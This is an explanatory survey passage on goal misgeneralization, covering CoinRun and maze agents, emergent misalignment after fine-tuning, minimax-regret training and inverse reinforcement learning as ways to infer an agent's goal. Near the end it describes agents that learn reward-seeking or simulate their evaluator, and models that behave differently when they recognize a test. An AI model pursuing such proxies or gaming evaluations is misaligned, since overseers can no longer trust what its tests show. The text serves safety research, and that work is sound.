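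Other researchers find emergent misalignment more predictable. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured the distance between questions and the harmful training examples in the model's activations before fine-tuning. Closer questions tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. They averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 questions and reported results from the network layer that worked best, so predictions for a single question are probably less accurate. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, predicted scores for individual questions from earlier activations and explained 20 to 50 percent of the variation. None of the several learning-rate schedules they tried gave a clearly better-behaved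 model for the same training loss.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because in all of them the starting model has a large effect on how the fine-tuned model generalizes, and the details of the fine-tuning run have a smaller one. A developer can fine-tune one pretrained model many times at modest cost to estimate how likely the next run is to generalize in a given way. Those odds may be different for a new pretrained model or a later version of the same one.

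The fine-tuning data still matter, including features that seem unrelated to what the data are meant to teach. When Li and colleagues rewrote harmful advice as computer code, and insecure code as advice, while keeping the content the same, misalignment fell by an average of 52.5 percent. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), a handful of good examples seemed to correct a misaligned model almost at once. The experimenters traced most of the effect to a difference in response length, and the rapid correction disappeared after they evened out the lengths.

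### Agents with more than one goal

An agent may not have a single goal, such as reaching the coin or reaching the end of the level. Several of the 100 agents that chose between a red line and a yellow gem had no preference, though they navigated well. Langosco and colleagues found different proxies in the part of one CoinRun agent that picks actions and the part that estimates future reward.

The best-studied case is the maze network that Mini and colleagues analyzed, which went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Three distances help predict its choice, but using them eliminates only a little over a third of the errors made by always guessing "cheese," so much of the choice remains unexplained.

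The researchers also looked for the two goals inside the network. About halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers for each picture, and 11 of these grids track where the cheese is, even though the mouse does not go to the cheese in some mazes. The researchers replaced those 11 grids with ones from another maze. This changed the network's most likely move at the fork in 40 percent of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 percent when it was in the same place. Changing one number in one grid was often enough to send the mouse to a spot with no cheese.

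The pull toward the corner seems to be partly separate from the pull toward the cheese. Mini and colleagues recorded the difference in the network's activations between a maze with cheese and the same maze without it. Subtracting this difference made the network less likely to go for the cheese. They computed a similar difference between a maze with a reachable square further up in the corner and one without. Adding that difference made the network more likely to go to the corner. Subtracting the first and adding the second together produced both effects. The control was incomplete, since adding the cheese difference did not make the network seek cheese more.

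Langosco's group trained 15 such networks, placing the cheese in regions that ranged from a single corner square to 15 by 15 squares. The networks from the two smallest regions did not pursue cheese outside the top-right five-by-five patch. Each of the other 13 was less likely to reach the cheese when the cheese was further from the corner or more steps from the fork. The straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese, which mattered for the network that Mini and colleagues studied most closely, had little or no effect in five of the 13 and the opposite effect in one.

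Mixed goals make the prior harder to specify. If the agent always pursues the cheese or always pursues the corner, an observer needs only the odds of one against the other. If the agent may pursue either depending on the maze, the observer needs odds for every rule that could decide between them, and training in which the cheese is always near the corner barely constrains that rule. A few test mazes wouldn't identify the rule either. A network that reaches the cheese in 71 percent of mazes will reach it in all of five randomly chosen mazes about 18 percent of the time, and an observer could easily mistake it for a pure cheese-seeker.

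One could still describe such a network as having a single goal that values both places and picks the better option. An agent with that goal would care how many steps away each place is, because later rewards count for less, but it would have no reason to care about the straight-line distance through the walls, which did affect this network's choice. Mini and colleagues suggest that seeing cheese nearby activates the network's pursuit of it. If so, predicting where the mouse will go requires knowing what it notices as well as what it values.

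## Whether more varied training breaks the tie

A designer who can't predict which goal a network will settle on can change the training levels so that pursuing the two goals no longer earns the same reward. Putting the coin in the middle of some CoinRun levels does this, because an agent that runs past it earns nothing.

The effect of a level with a moved coin depends on when the designer uses it. During training, it changes the agent, so the designer may end up with a different agent than ordinary levels would have produced. After training, it works as a test that shows what kind of agent the designer already has, without changing the parameters. A designer who runs a finished agent through 100 of these levels and sees it miss the coin in 80 has learned something important, but the agent still runs past coins.

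Varied training also makes the training record more informative. In the invented example from earlier, an agent pursuing the coin misses a moved coin 5 percent of the time, and an agent pursuing the end of the level misses it 80 percent of the time. The observer starts with odds of 3 to 7 that the agent is pursuing the coin. If a trained agent collects ten moved coins in a row, those odds become about 2.5 million to 1. The training behavior is no longer equally likely under the two goals, so premise 2 of the argument is false for this pair of goals.

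### Which kind of variety counts

The CoinRun agents trained on 100,000 varied levels, but the coin's position never varied, so another million such levels would have changed nothing. Langosco and colleagues conclude that preventing the failure takes "diversity of a different sort."

More varied training helps when it makes the two goals call for different behavior. "Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning" tests this with a series of CoinRun agents, varying how many training levels had a randomly placed coin. With random coins in just 2 percent of the levels, the agents ran past the coin far less often in the test levels, and more random coins reduced the failure further. At the default of 100,000 levels, 2 percent is only 2,000, and even fewer of those would have penalized running right, since an agent that ignores the coin sometimes hits it by accident.

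The maze agent was harder to correct. Langosco's group placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner and varied its size from 1 to 16. As the region grew, the agents did better in mazes where the cheese could be anywhere, but they kept relying on location until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner no longer always led to the cheese in training.

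Shah and colleagues also varied how far the coin could be from the end of the level. When they spread the coin's position evenly over the rightmost 20 percent of the level, the agents learned to collect coins placed anywhere. The researchers chose positions in steps of 10 percent of the level's length, so about two-thirds of these training levels had the coin short of the end, by at most a fifth of the level.

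The layout of the two games may explain why training on a narrow band of positions was enough in CoinRun but not in the maze. A CoinRun character crosses the whole level as it moves right, so an agent that learns to take any coin it meets can do so wherever the coin is. In a maze, the route to the upper right corner may never pass the cheese. If the cheese is always near that corner during training, an agent can earn full reward by going there and then looking for cheese, so it never has to learn to look elsewhere.

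Adding the right situations also fixed Monster Gridworld, where longer training episodes let agents experience a world without monsters. Shah and colleagues note that the developers of the agent that followed a bot into penalties suggested training it with a wider range of bots, so that it learns when following is worthwhile.

### When distinguishing levels are too rare

Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a result about how rare distinguishing levels can be before ordinary training may ignore them. Their Theorem 1 uses four quantities:

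- $\alpha$ is the share of training levels that distinguish the goals.
- $\beta$ is the share of distinguishing levels after deployment.
- $C$ is the amount of return that an agent pursuing the proxy can lose in a distinguishing level.
- $\varepsilon$ is the training tolerance.

Returns run from 0 to 1. The tolerance $\varepsilon$ is needed because real training stops after a finite time, so the policy it produces has an average return within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible but is not necessarily optimal.

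The theorem covers training distributions with $\alpha \le \varepsilon$. For these, at least one policy within tolerance pursues the proxy perfectly after deployment and falls more than $\beta C$ short of the best possible return there.

The proof constructs such a policy. The policy acts optimally for the proxy in every level, and in distinguishing levels it chooses a proxy-optimal behavior that loses more than $C$ under the intended goal. It loses nothing in non-distinguishing levels, by definition, and at most 1 in distinguishing levels, so its average loss in training is at most $\alpha$, which is within the tolerance. After deployment it loses more than $C$ in a share $\beta$ of levels.

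Suppose the tolerance in the five-cell corridor is 5 percent. In 2 percent of the training levels, the agent starts in cell 3 with the coin in cell 2, and the rest are the ordinary level with the coin in cell 5. An agent that always walks right and stops in cell 5 has an average return of about 0.714, and the best possible average is about 0.734. The difference of 0.02 is within the tolerance, so this agent counts as near-optimal. If 90 percent of the levels after deployment have the coin behind the agent, the agent that walks right gets an average of about 0.073, and the best possible average is about 0.973.

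Now suppose that 5 percent of the training levels have the coin behind the agent and the tolerance is 2 percent. An agent that walks right and stops loses 0.05 on average, which exceeds the tolerance. But an agent that visits cell 5 first and then turns back for the coin earns 0.656 in those levels instead of 1, so it loses only about 0.017 on average, which is within tolerance. Making distinguishing levels more common than the tolerance therefore rules out the ways of pursuing a proxy that lose the most reward, but leaves others.

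The theorem shows only that the wrong goal can survive training. Whether it survives depends on inductive bias, which Abdel Sadek and colleagues deliberately leave out. Designers also can't directly measure $\varepsilon$ for a particular network and game, so they can't use the theorem to calculate how many distinguishing levels are enough.

### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training overlooks rare levels because it maximizes average return. Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose an objective that doesn't depend on how common a level is. The regret of a policy in a level is the difference between the best return that any policy could get there and the return that this policy gets:

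$$G^R(\pi;\theta)=\max_{\pi'}V^R(\pi';\theta)-V^R(\pi;\theta).$$

The minimax expected regret objective is to find the policy with the lowest worst-case average regret. The worst case for each policy is the mixture of levels that an adversary who has examined the policy would choose to make its average regret as high as possible.

Theorem 2 concerns any policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the minimum. Such a policy falls at most $\varepsilon$ short of the best possible return after deployment, whatever mixture of levels it meets there, as long as those levels were available to the adversary. The proof is a short chain:

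$$G^R(\pi;\Lambda^{\rm Deploy})\ \le\ \max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi;\Lambda)\ \le\ \min_{\pi'}\max_{\Lambda}G^R(\pi';\Lambda)+\varepsilon\ =\ \varepsilon.$$

Here $\Lambda$ is a mixture of levels. The first inequality holds because regret on the deployment mixture can't exceed regret on the worst mixture. The second restates the assumption about the policy. The final minimum is zero because the agent can see which level it is in, so a single policy can act optimally in every level.

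In the corridor with the coin behind the agent, the agent that walks right and stops has a regret of 1, and the one that turns back has a regret of about 0.344. With a tolerance of 0.05, the objective excludes both, even if that level makes up only one in a billion training levels, because the training mixture doesn't appear in the formula. The objective doesn't exclude an agent that pursues the proxy but loses little return by doing so. At the discount factor of 0.999 used for CoinRun, an agent could make a 50-step detour to the proxy before every coin and lose less than 5 percent of its return.

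Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove the converse, that any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return on every mixture of levels must be within $\varepsilon$ of minimizing worst-case regret. Training methods other than minimax regret may also happen to find such policies.

The guarantee weakens if its assumptions fail. If the agent and the adversary reach a balance with the adversary still up to $\delta$ short of the worst mixture, the possible shortfall after deployment rises to $\varepsilon+\delta$. The guarantee also weakens when the agent can't see everything relevant about the level. Suppose some levels hide a prize behind one of two identical doors and allow one try. The best any agent can do against an adversary is choose at random, which gives an average regret of 0.5. An agent that also misses half the visible coins in other levels has the same worst-case regret, so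 the objective does not reward it for improving. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest a refinement of the objective that could address this.

An adversary that picks the levels where the agent gets the lowest return ends up with many unsolvable levels, because the agent gets no return in those either. When the researchers tried this in the cheese maze, the cheese was out of reach in around 80 percent of the adversary's levels for most training mixtures, compared with about 18 percent of the ordinary corner levels. The agents performed badly even in ordinary mazes. Choosing levels by regret avoids the problem because every policy has zero regret in an impossible level.

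### Results in three grid-worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared ordinary and adversarial training in their three grid-worlds, where the proxy goals are reaching the top left corner, reaching a dish and collecting keys. They set the share of distinguishing levels in training to zero, to values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and to 100%, then tested all the agents on distinguishing levels.

Ordinary training drew levels at random from the fixed mixture. In the corner and keys games, the agents pursued the proxy unless at least about 10 percent of the training levels distinguished the goals. In the dish game, about 1 percent was enough. In each game, the agents that pursued the proxy still did well in levels where the goals agree, so they had kept their skills.

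These thresholds differ from the 2 percent that worked in CoinRun, and they can shift when only the agent's input changes. In the dish game, the agent sees the maze as a stack of grids, one of which marks the cheese. The researchers had marked the dish in six grids to make it more prominent. When they marked it in only one, ordinary training was fairly robust even with very few distinguishing levels. Marking it in more grids made training much more likely to fail. The share of distinguishing levels that was enough for one network and game is therefore weak evidence of how many another needs.

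Longer training helped a little. With 1 distinguishing level in 1,000, agents in the dish game gradually stopped pursuing the dish when training continued past the usual 200 million steps. We would expect this from Theorem 1, since longer training should reduce the tolerance. When distinguishing levels were rarer still, even 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training did not match what most adversarial methods achieved in 200 million.

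The researchers used two existing adversarial methods. Prioritized level replay draws random levels, estimates the agent's regret in each, stores the 4,096 with the highest estimates and trains the agent on those. ACCEL does the same but also makes altered copies of stored levels, for example by adding a wall or moving the mouse's starting square, and keeps the copies with high estimated regret. In the main experiments, these alterations could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one. In the two cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes with either method and 40 minutes with ordinary training.

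Both methods usually gave the agent many more distinguishing levels than the original mixture contained, so the agents generalized better. In the corner game, every adversarial method succeeded when 1 percent of levels were distinguishing, and some succeeded with fewer. ACCEL did well in all three games at every share of distinguishing levels above zero, including 1 in 100,000, but only when the researchers gave it the exact regret.

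The other adversarial variants failed when distinguishing levels were too rare, even though Theorem 2 sets no minimum share. A method that selects from randomly drawn levels can't select a kind that never comes up, and may take a long time to find one that comes up once in 100,000 draws. ACCEL found plenty of distinguishing levels, even when the original mixture contained none, but only after the researchers chose to let it move the cheese to a random spot as one of its alterations.

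Agents that did well on average also failed in some cases. The researchers took one maze, moved the cheese to each of 122 possible squares, and ran one agent from each training setup in every version. Agents from the better methods found the cheese in more positions, but some still missed cheese that other agents reached.

The researchers also tried restricting distinguishing levels to mazes with the cheese in a small square around the corner. Ordinary training did badly whatever the size of the square, while the adversarial methods sometimes produced agents that found cheese anywhere in the maze.

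### Estimating regret

Regret depends on the best possible return in a level, which is rarely known. The researchers could calculate it in their grid-worlds, but for each level of the keys game, their program compared 21,600 possible orders for collecting keys and opening chests. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* calls exact regret intractable in complex environments because it requires the optimal policy.

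 Practical methods therefore use rough substitutes.

These experiments estimated regret by subtracting the agent's current average return in a level from the highest return it had ever achieved there. This works if the agent sometimes succeeds by luck. The estimate is least reliable for an agent that pursues the proxy and never reaches the intended goal by chance. If an agent always runs past the coin in some level, for example, its best and current returns there are both 0, so its estimated regret is 0, although its true regret may be close to 1.

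Something like this seems to have happened in the keys game. Chests are scarce in the levels that distinguish the two goals, so the agent rarely got a high return there by chance. ACCEL did worse than ordinary training when it used estimated regret. Making many altered copies of levels seems to have hurt, because it multiplied the ones that the faulty estimate favored.

Other substitutes could have the same weakness. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) favors levels by "learnability," defined as $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the agent's success rate in the level. The score peaks at 0.25 for levels the agent solves half the time. If an agent always runs past the coin in a level, $p=0$ and the level scores 0, so training would pass over it even though it would correct the agent. Learnability may teach skills well, but according to Abdel Sadek and colleagues, nobody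 had studied it as a remedy for goal misgeneralization as of 2025.

Finding the levels also gets harder as environments grow. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that replay methods fail in larger environments because they depend on random generation to produce useful levels. It proposes a program that learns to generate levels without having to lay out each one in full beforehand.

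### What the designer has to supply

Neither theorem requires the designer to know what the proxy is. This is an advantage because the designer would not have to predict, for example, that a CoinRun agent would learn to run right. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the designer can train the agent in levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy once those levels have been identified, and that the reward is correct in them.

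The standard CoinRun generator doesn't meet the first assumption because it never moves the coin. An adversary limited to its levels would find nothing wrong with an agent that runs to the right. Letting the coin's position vary takes a small change to the program, but someone has to think of it.

Shah and colleagues regard this as a core difficulty, because any training set has many features that never change. They imagine an AI assistant trained before the COVID-19 pandemic to schedule a user's social life. The user always met friends in restaurants, so "book a restaurant" and "arrange what she prefers" fit the training data equally well. To separate these goals, the designers would have needed training cases in which she preferred video calls, and before 2020 they had little reason to include any. Shah and colleagues list other conditions that stay constant in training data, such as plentiful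 clean water in developed countries and the absence of a major world war.

Even in a simple task, it can be hard to guess which variation matters. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter language model, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as $x+y-3$. In every example, the model had to ask the user for two unknown values before answering. It then handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly. When there were no unknowns, it asked a pointless question before answering, such as what the value of 6 was. Its behavior fit the goal of asking at least one question. Someone who had tested only expressions with one or three unknowns would have concluded that the number of unknowns didn't matter.

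The second assumption is easy to meet in CoinRun, where the reward is always at the coin. It is harder to meet when people supply the reward. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an OpenAI language model that was trained with human feedback to be helpful, truthful and harmless, but gave detailed advice on shoplifting. For most questions, an informative answer is also helpful and harmless, so only harmful questions distinguish the intended goal from the goal of being informative. But the people who rated the model's answers were told to put helpfulness first, and one of InstructGPT's developers guessed that their ratings of informative answers to harmful questions were quite noisy. If so, adding more harmful questions would have given the model a mixed signal about which goal to pursue.

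A reward that is wrong in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy can do more damage under adversarial training. Suppose a designer wants the agent to reach the coin but writes a reward for reaching the end of the level. Moving the coin doesn't change the reward, and an adversary would find levels where the agent stops for the coin, so training would teach it not to.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that their approach should improve as AI systems become more capable, because a more capable adversary will be better at finding or constructing the rare levels that matter. This is plausible, but the reward in those levels may still be wrong, because people are often less sure what they want in unusual situations.

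### The proxies that remain

Moving the coin during training distinguishes the goal of getting the coin from the goal of reaching the end of the level. It also removes similar proxies, such as "go right" and "reach the wall." When Langosco and colleagues made the end wall permeable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there, although its own estimate of future reward was highest just before the wall. An agent trying to go right or reach the wall would miss some moved coins and lose reward.

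But a coin in CoinRun is also a yellow object, so moving it doesn't separate "reach the coin" from "reach the yellow thing." The yellow-line maze shows that this can matter. The goal's position already varied in training, but the goal was always both yellow and a line.

In a small example from Shah and colleagues, an assistant learns to book flights by finding weights for price, number of stops and night flying that reproduce a user's past choices. The user's true weights are −1, −5 and −3, so she dislikes all three, and stops most of all. In both recorded choices she took a non-stop night flight over alternatives with a stop. Weights of 1, −5 and 2 also reproduce both choices, but an assistant with those weights prefers expensive night flights.

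Suppose the designers add a case in which she takes the cheaper of two otherwise identical flights. This rules out a positive weight on price, and with it the assistant that likes to spend money. Weights of −1, −5 and 2 still fit all three choices, so the assistant may still prefer to fly at night. Ruling that out takes another case, in which two flights differ only in the time of day. Each case removes only the goals that it penalizes, and a real environment has far more than three features.

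Agents can also keep an old goal because of the order in which they were trained. Brown and Young trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and then retrained copies of them to reach a different object. Each stage lasted 3 million steps. They tested all 108 agents on 276 pairs of objects, most of which the agents had never seen together.

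Training did not constrain how an agent should choose between two such objects, but the choices were orderly. Brown and Young used some of the pairs to score each object for each agent, and the scores correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs. Shape usually mattered more than color in these experiments, the opposite of what the yellow-gem result suggested.

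The agent remained attracted to features of the first object after the second stage, even when the second object didn't share them. This makes sense because the second-stage mazes contained only the new object, so the agent was never penalized for going toward the old one. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent valued that feature more and learned to value the new object's other feature much less. Retraining a CoinRun agent on levels with moved coins may therefore not replace what it learned on the old levels. The result depends in part on whether the new levels penalize running to the end.

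Brown and Young could partly predict such effects with a simple model in which training raises the value of an object's features. They fitted 57 parameters to the behavior of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. A version fitted only to agents with one stage of training also predicted the choices of agents with two. But they trained each agent from a single random seed and used one kind of network in one kind of maze, so it is unclear how far the method extends.

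Variety may also make some proxies more likely. An agent trained on a single game can earn full reward by following a rule that works only there, such as "go right," but the rule stops working once training includes many different tasks. Reward-seeking, which means choosing actions by what the agent believes its grader rewards, works in all of them. *Physics of RL*, a post on the forum LessWrong, explores this with a mathematical toy model in which more diverse reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Even when reward-seeking starts out very improbable, enough diversity lets it dominate by the end of training. The post presents this as a hypothesis, and a toy model can't show how often it happens in real systems. The underlying difficulty doesn't depend on the toy model, though. Friedl and colleagues prove that an agent may learn to simulate its evaluator even if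 every evaluation in training is correct, and no amount of variety penalizes that agent while the evaluations stay correct.

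## Whether a held-out test breaks the tie

A designer who suspects that a trained CoinRun agent is heading for the end of the level can check without retraining it by using a held-out test, a situation kept out of training and used afterwards to see what the agent does. To tell which of two named goals the agent is pursuing, the designer needs a level that distinguishes them.

A held-out test supplies evidence that ordinary levels cannot. In the corridor level with the start in cell 3 and the coin in cell 2, for example, an agent with either goal might go the wrong way 10 percent of the time. A single step to the left would then raise the odds that the goal is the coin from 3:7 to 27:7.

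### Learning a goal by choosing the environments

Amin and Singh work out how much an observer could learn by choosing every environment, even without a particular rival goal in mind. In their model, each of $d$ states has a fixed reward. The observer can connect the states in any way and sees what the agent would do in each state.

The observer begins by finding the states with the highest and lowest rewards. It pairs up the states and, in each state, lets the agent either stay or jump to the other state in the pair. An agent that stays values its current state at least as much as the other. All the pairs fit into one environment, so a single experiment halves the list of candidates for the highest reward. The observer pairs up the remaining candidates and repeats this until one is left, then finds the lowest reward in the same way.

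All the other states then get a value relative to these two. The observer turns the best and worst states into traps that the agent can't leave. In any other state $s$, the agent can stay and collect $R(s)$ at every step, or take a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability $\alpha$ and to the best with probability $1-\alpha$. If it gambles, then

$$\alpha R_{\min}+(1-\alpha)R_{\max}\ \ge\ R(s),$$

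and if it stays, the gamble is worth no more than $R(s)$.

On a scale from 0 for the worst state to 1 for the best, the gamble is worth $1-\alpha$. If a state is worth 0.3, the agent takes a gamble worth 0.5, refuses one worth 0.25 and takes one worth 0.375. After those three experiments, the observer knows the state is worth between 0.25 and 0.375. Each further experiment halves the range for all the states at once, because each state can have its own $\alpha$.

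The number of environments the observer needs to find every reward to within $\varepsilon$ grows like $\log(d/\varepsilon)$. The corridor's 25 states take 16 experiments: five to find the best state, five to find the worst, and six more to measure the rest to within 0.01. A million states would take 46.

At the end, the observer knows the reward function except for rescaling and shifting. (The guarantee leaves out an agent that values every state equally.)

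A single experiment can separate two named goals. The observer can offer the corridor agent a choice between being in cell 2 with the coin and being in cell 5 while the coin is in cell 2. An agent pursuing the coin prefers the first, and an agent pursuing cell 5 prefers the second.

### When the observer can't build every environment

Amin and Singh call the power to connect states at will unrealistic, so they also study an observer who can only put up walls in a 10-by-10 grid. This observer keeps track of every reward function that still fits the agent's behavior. For each available maze, a program computes how many of those reward functions the agent's behavior would eliminate in the worst case, and the observer picks the maze with the highest count. The set starts with every possible way of assigning rewards to the squares, so the observer doesn't have to think of rival goals one by one.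 Amin and Singh prove that this greedy rule does nearly as well as the best possible strategy if it is allowed more experiments by a logarithmic factor.

In their simulations, one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest were worth nothing. The best guess from a single maze was off by more than 5 on its worst square. After 25 mazes, the greedy rule had reduced that error to about 0.27, but mazes with randomly placed walls only to about 0.97. The random mazes also seemed to stop helping, perhaps because more mazes of the same kind could add no new information.

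In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017) also let the observer offer extra rewards, and the number of demonstrations needed then no longer depends on the number of states. This would work with a mouse or a person, but not with a finished CoinRun agent, because its parameters no longer change and it can't see any reward that an experimenter adds.

The same paper also covers the case where the observer cannot choose the environments. The observer is then not guaranteed to ever identify the reward, because the same task may keep coming up. The observer can still keep the number of serious mistakes in predicting the behavior below a bound that grows roughly with the square of the number of states. A company that releases an agent without testing it is in a similar position, because it doesn't control when the goals conflict, and each conflict it learns from is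 a failure that has already happened.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026), the newest work in this line, gives a precise account of what a limited set of environments leaves unknown. Its learner first visits each available environment in turn, then repeatedly chooses the one where the agent's behavior depends most on the parts of the reward the learner knows least about. In a task with 100 random mazes, choosing mazes this way from the start took 20 demonstrations to reach the accuracy that cycling through all the mazes reached with 100.

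The rule often selected unsolvable mazes, in which walls blocked all three rewarding squares. The agent then wandered at random, which showed that no square it could reach was worth more than any other.

Their Theorem 3.7 splits the error in a new environment into two parts. The first shrinks with more demonstrations. The second comes from aspects of the reward that none of the available environments reveals, and no number of demonstrations reduces it. An observer who can use only the standard CoinRun generator, which always puts the coin at the end, faces this second kind of error.

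### What the observer has to assume

These results hold only if the reward is a fixed function of states that the observer knows. If the agent's goal depends on something missing from the observer's description of the states, such as the date, the method will return a wrong answer without warning. Villin and colleagues instead assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, so the same problem arises if the list of features is incomplete.

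The results also need a link between reward and behavior, which *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) calls a behavioral model. Amin and Singh assume that the agent always acts optimally. Villin and colleagues assume that it takes better actions more often, with a known amount of randomness, and show that their error bounds grow in proportion to how far the agent falls short of this ideal. If a CoinRun agent dies on its way to a coin, an observer who assumes optimal behavior could conclude that the coin wasn't its goal.

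An observer can partly check these assumptions, as Brown and Young did when they scored objects for each agent in their mazes. If a single score per object accounts for an agent's choices, it picks object $A$ over object $B$ with probability

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(v_A-v_B)}},$$

where $v_A$ and $v_B$ are the two scores. An agent that picks a red cross over a blue ring 73 percent of the time, and the ring over a green diamond 73 percent of the time, should then pick the cross over the diamond about 88 percent of the time. The scores held up well on pairs that Brown and Young had not used to fit them, so in these mazes some tests did say something about the rest.

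That may not hold elsewhere. The maze network sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner, and its choice depended partly on the straight-line distance to the cheese. One fixed score for "cheese" and one for "corner" would therefore predict its choices poorly. It seems wise to hold back some tests and check whether the goal inferred from the others predicts their results.

### A wall the agent could run through

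Langosco and colleagues used a held-out test to separate two proxies, "go right" and "reach the wall at the end." In their levels with a permeable end wall, an agent whose goal was to be at the wall should have stopped there or come back after passing through.

Their agent kept running in all 114 episodes. If the episodes are independent, an agent that stopped more than about 2.6 percent of the time would be unlikely to produce this result. "Go right" is much the better description of this agent.

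The training algorithm also produces a critic, which estimates future reward, alongside the actor, which picks actions. Both are parts of one network and share the layers that process the picture. To see what raised the critic's estimates, the experimenters collected them for 950 images from different stages of levels, some with a coin in view and some without. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage.

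The agent did not stop just before the permeable wall in any of the 114 cases, even though the critic's estimate peaked there. Inferring the agent's goal from the critic would therefore have given the wrong prediction every time.

The coin result also differs from what *Understanding RL Vision* found, where coins appeared to raise the CoinRun network's estimate. That network had trained for much longer, which may explain the difference. The levels may also explain it, since only Langosco's group varied the coin and the stage of the level separately.

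Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that other goals might explain what their agents did. A plausible proxy was enough for their purposes, but it isn't enough for a designer who wants to predict what an agent will do next.

### Coins collected by accident

Agents that ignore a moved coin still collect it by accident in some levels, which makes success rates hard to interpret. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent with the same number of levels and steps as Langosco's group and tested it on 50,000 levels with randomly placed coins. It collected the coin in 59.13 percent of them.

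A crude program that switched at random between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right collected the coin in 55.50 percent of the levels, so the earlier figure alone does not show that the agent was aiming for the coin but was clumsy.

With 50,000 levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is more than ten times its standard error, so chance doesn't explain it. But the agent may not have been pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues think it may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava, and so got further and ran into more coins by accident. When they watched it play to check this, they saw it jump against the right-hand wall of one level indefinitely while the coin lay in plain view behind it.

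The crude program is a poor baseline because it differs from the agent in skill as well as in goal. A better baseline would play as well as the agent without being able to see the coin. Langosco and colleagues came closer to this by making the coin invisible. Their ordinary agents, which had always trained with the coin at the end, missed the coin less often than this baseline implied, which could mean they were weakly inclined to seek it.

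The success rate alone isn't enough to tell which goal the agent learned. Suppose an agent pursuing the coin would collect it 95 percent of the time, and one ignoring it would collect it as often as the crude program does. An agent that went for the coin in only 9 percent of levels would then also score about 59 percent. An agent that never went for the coin could score the same if it dodged monsters a little better than the program.

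### How many levels a test needs

Accidental successes also make each test level less informative. Suppose, with invented rates, that an agent pursuing the coin collects it in 95 percent of test levels and an agent ignoring it collects it in 55 percent. If the agent is in fact pursuing the coin, the logarithm of the odds in favor of that goal grows on average, per level, by

$$0.95\ln\frac{0.95}{0.55}+0.05\ln\frac{0.05}{0.45}\approx 0.41.$$

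Starting from even odds, reaching 100 to 1 means reaching a logarithm of 4.61, which takes about 12 levels.

The designer can do much better by placing coins where an agent running right would rarely touch them, for example on a high ledge. If accidental successes fall to 5 percent, the average gain is 2.65 per level and two levels are enough.

| | Coins at random spots | Coins off the path |
|---|---|---|
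| Agent pursuing the coin collects it | 95% | 95% |
| Agent ignoring the coin collects it | 55% | 5% |
| Effect of one collected coin on the odds for "coin" | multiplied by 1.7 | multiplied by 19 |
| Effect of one missed coin on the odds for "coin" | divided by 9 | divided by 19 |
| Levels needed for 100 to 1, if the agent pursues the coin | about 12 | about 2 |
| Levels needed for 100 to 1, if it ignores the coin | about 7 | about 2 |

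Coins off the path may also be harder to reach for an agent that pursues them. If its success rate fell to 60 percent, the designer would need about four levels, still fewer than 12.

Needing fewer levels hardly matters in CoinRun, because a computer can easily run thousands of them. It would matter for a robot, or for a test in which a person has to judge every result. Coins off the path are also preferable because the designer doesn't need to know the accidental rate as precisely. With coins at random spots, if an agent ignoring the coin might collect it anywhere between 55 and 60 percent of the time, a score of 59 percent is ambiguous even after a million levels. With coins off the path, an agent that never went for the coin would score about 5 percent, and one that went for it in 9 percent of levels would score about 13 percent. An uncertainty of a point or two in the accidental rate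 would not hide that difference.

### What a test leaves open

Each test distinguishes some goals but not others. The table shows what agents with four different goals should do in four kinds of level, assuming the designers want the agent to collect coins of any color.

| Level | "Reach the coin" | "Reach something yellow" | "Go right" | "Reach the end wall" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary level | runs to the end | runs to the end | runs to the end | runs to the end |
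| Yellow coin on a ledge off the path | takes the coin | takes the coin | runs past | runs past |
| Permeable end wall, no coin | no clear prediction | no clear prediction | runs through the wall | stays at the wall |
| Red coin and yellow gem on separate ledges | takes the red coin | takes the yellow gem | runs past both | runs past both |

A test with two possible outcomes can at best halve a list of candidate goals. Ten well-chosen tests could therefore distinguish about a thousand candidates, the same logarithmic growth Amin and Singh found. But this only works for goals on the list. A designer who never thought of "something yellow" would have no reason to put a yellow gem in a level, and an agent pursuing yellow things would pass by taking every moved yellow coin.

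A passed test tells us how an agent will behave elsewhere only if the same goal produces its behavior in both settings. *Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* notes that methods for inferring goals from behavior typically assume the behavior is stationary, optimal, and independent of how the observer collects the data. A model that behaves differently when it recognizes a test violates the third assumption. A CoinRun agent has no way to recognize a test, but its behavior may still depend on details that differ between the test and normal use. If every test maze had placed the cheese close to the mouse, the maze network with mixed goals would have appeared to pursue cheese much more consistently than it did.

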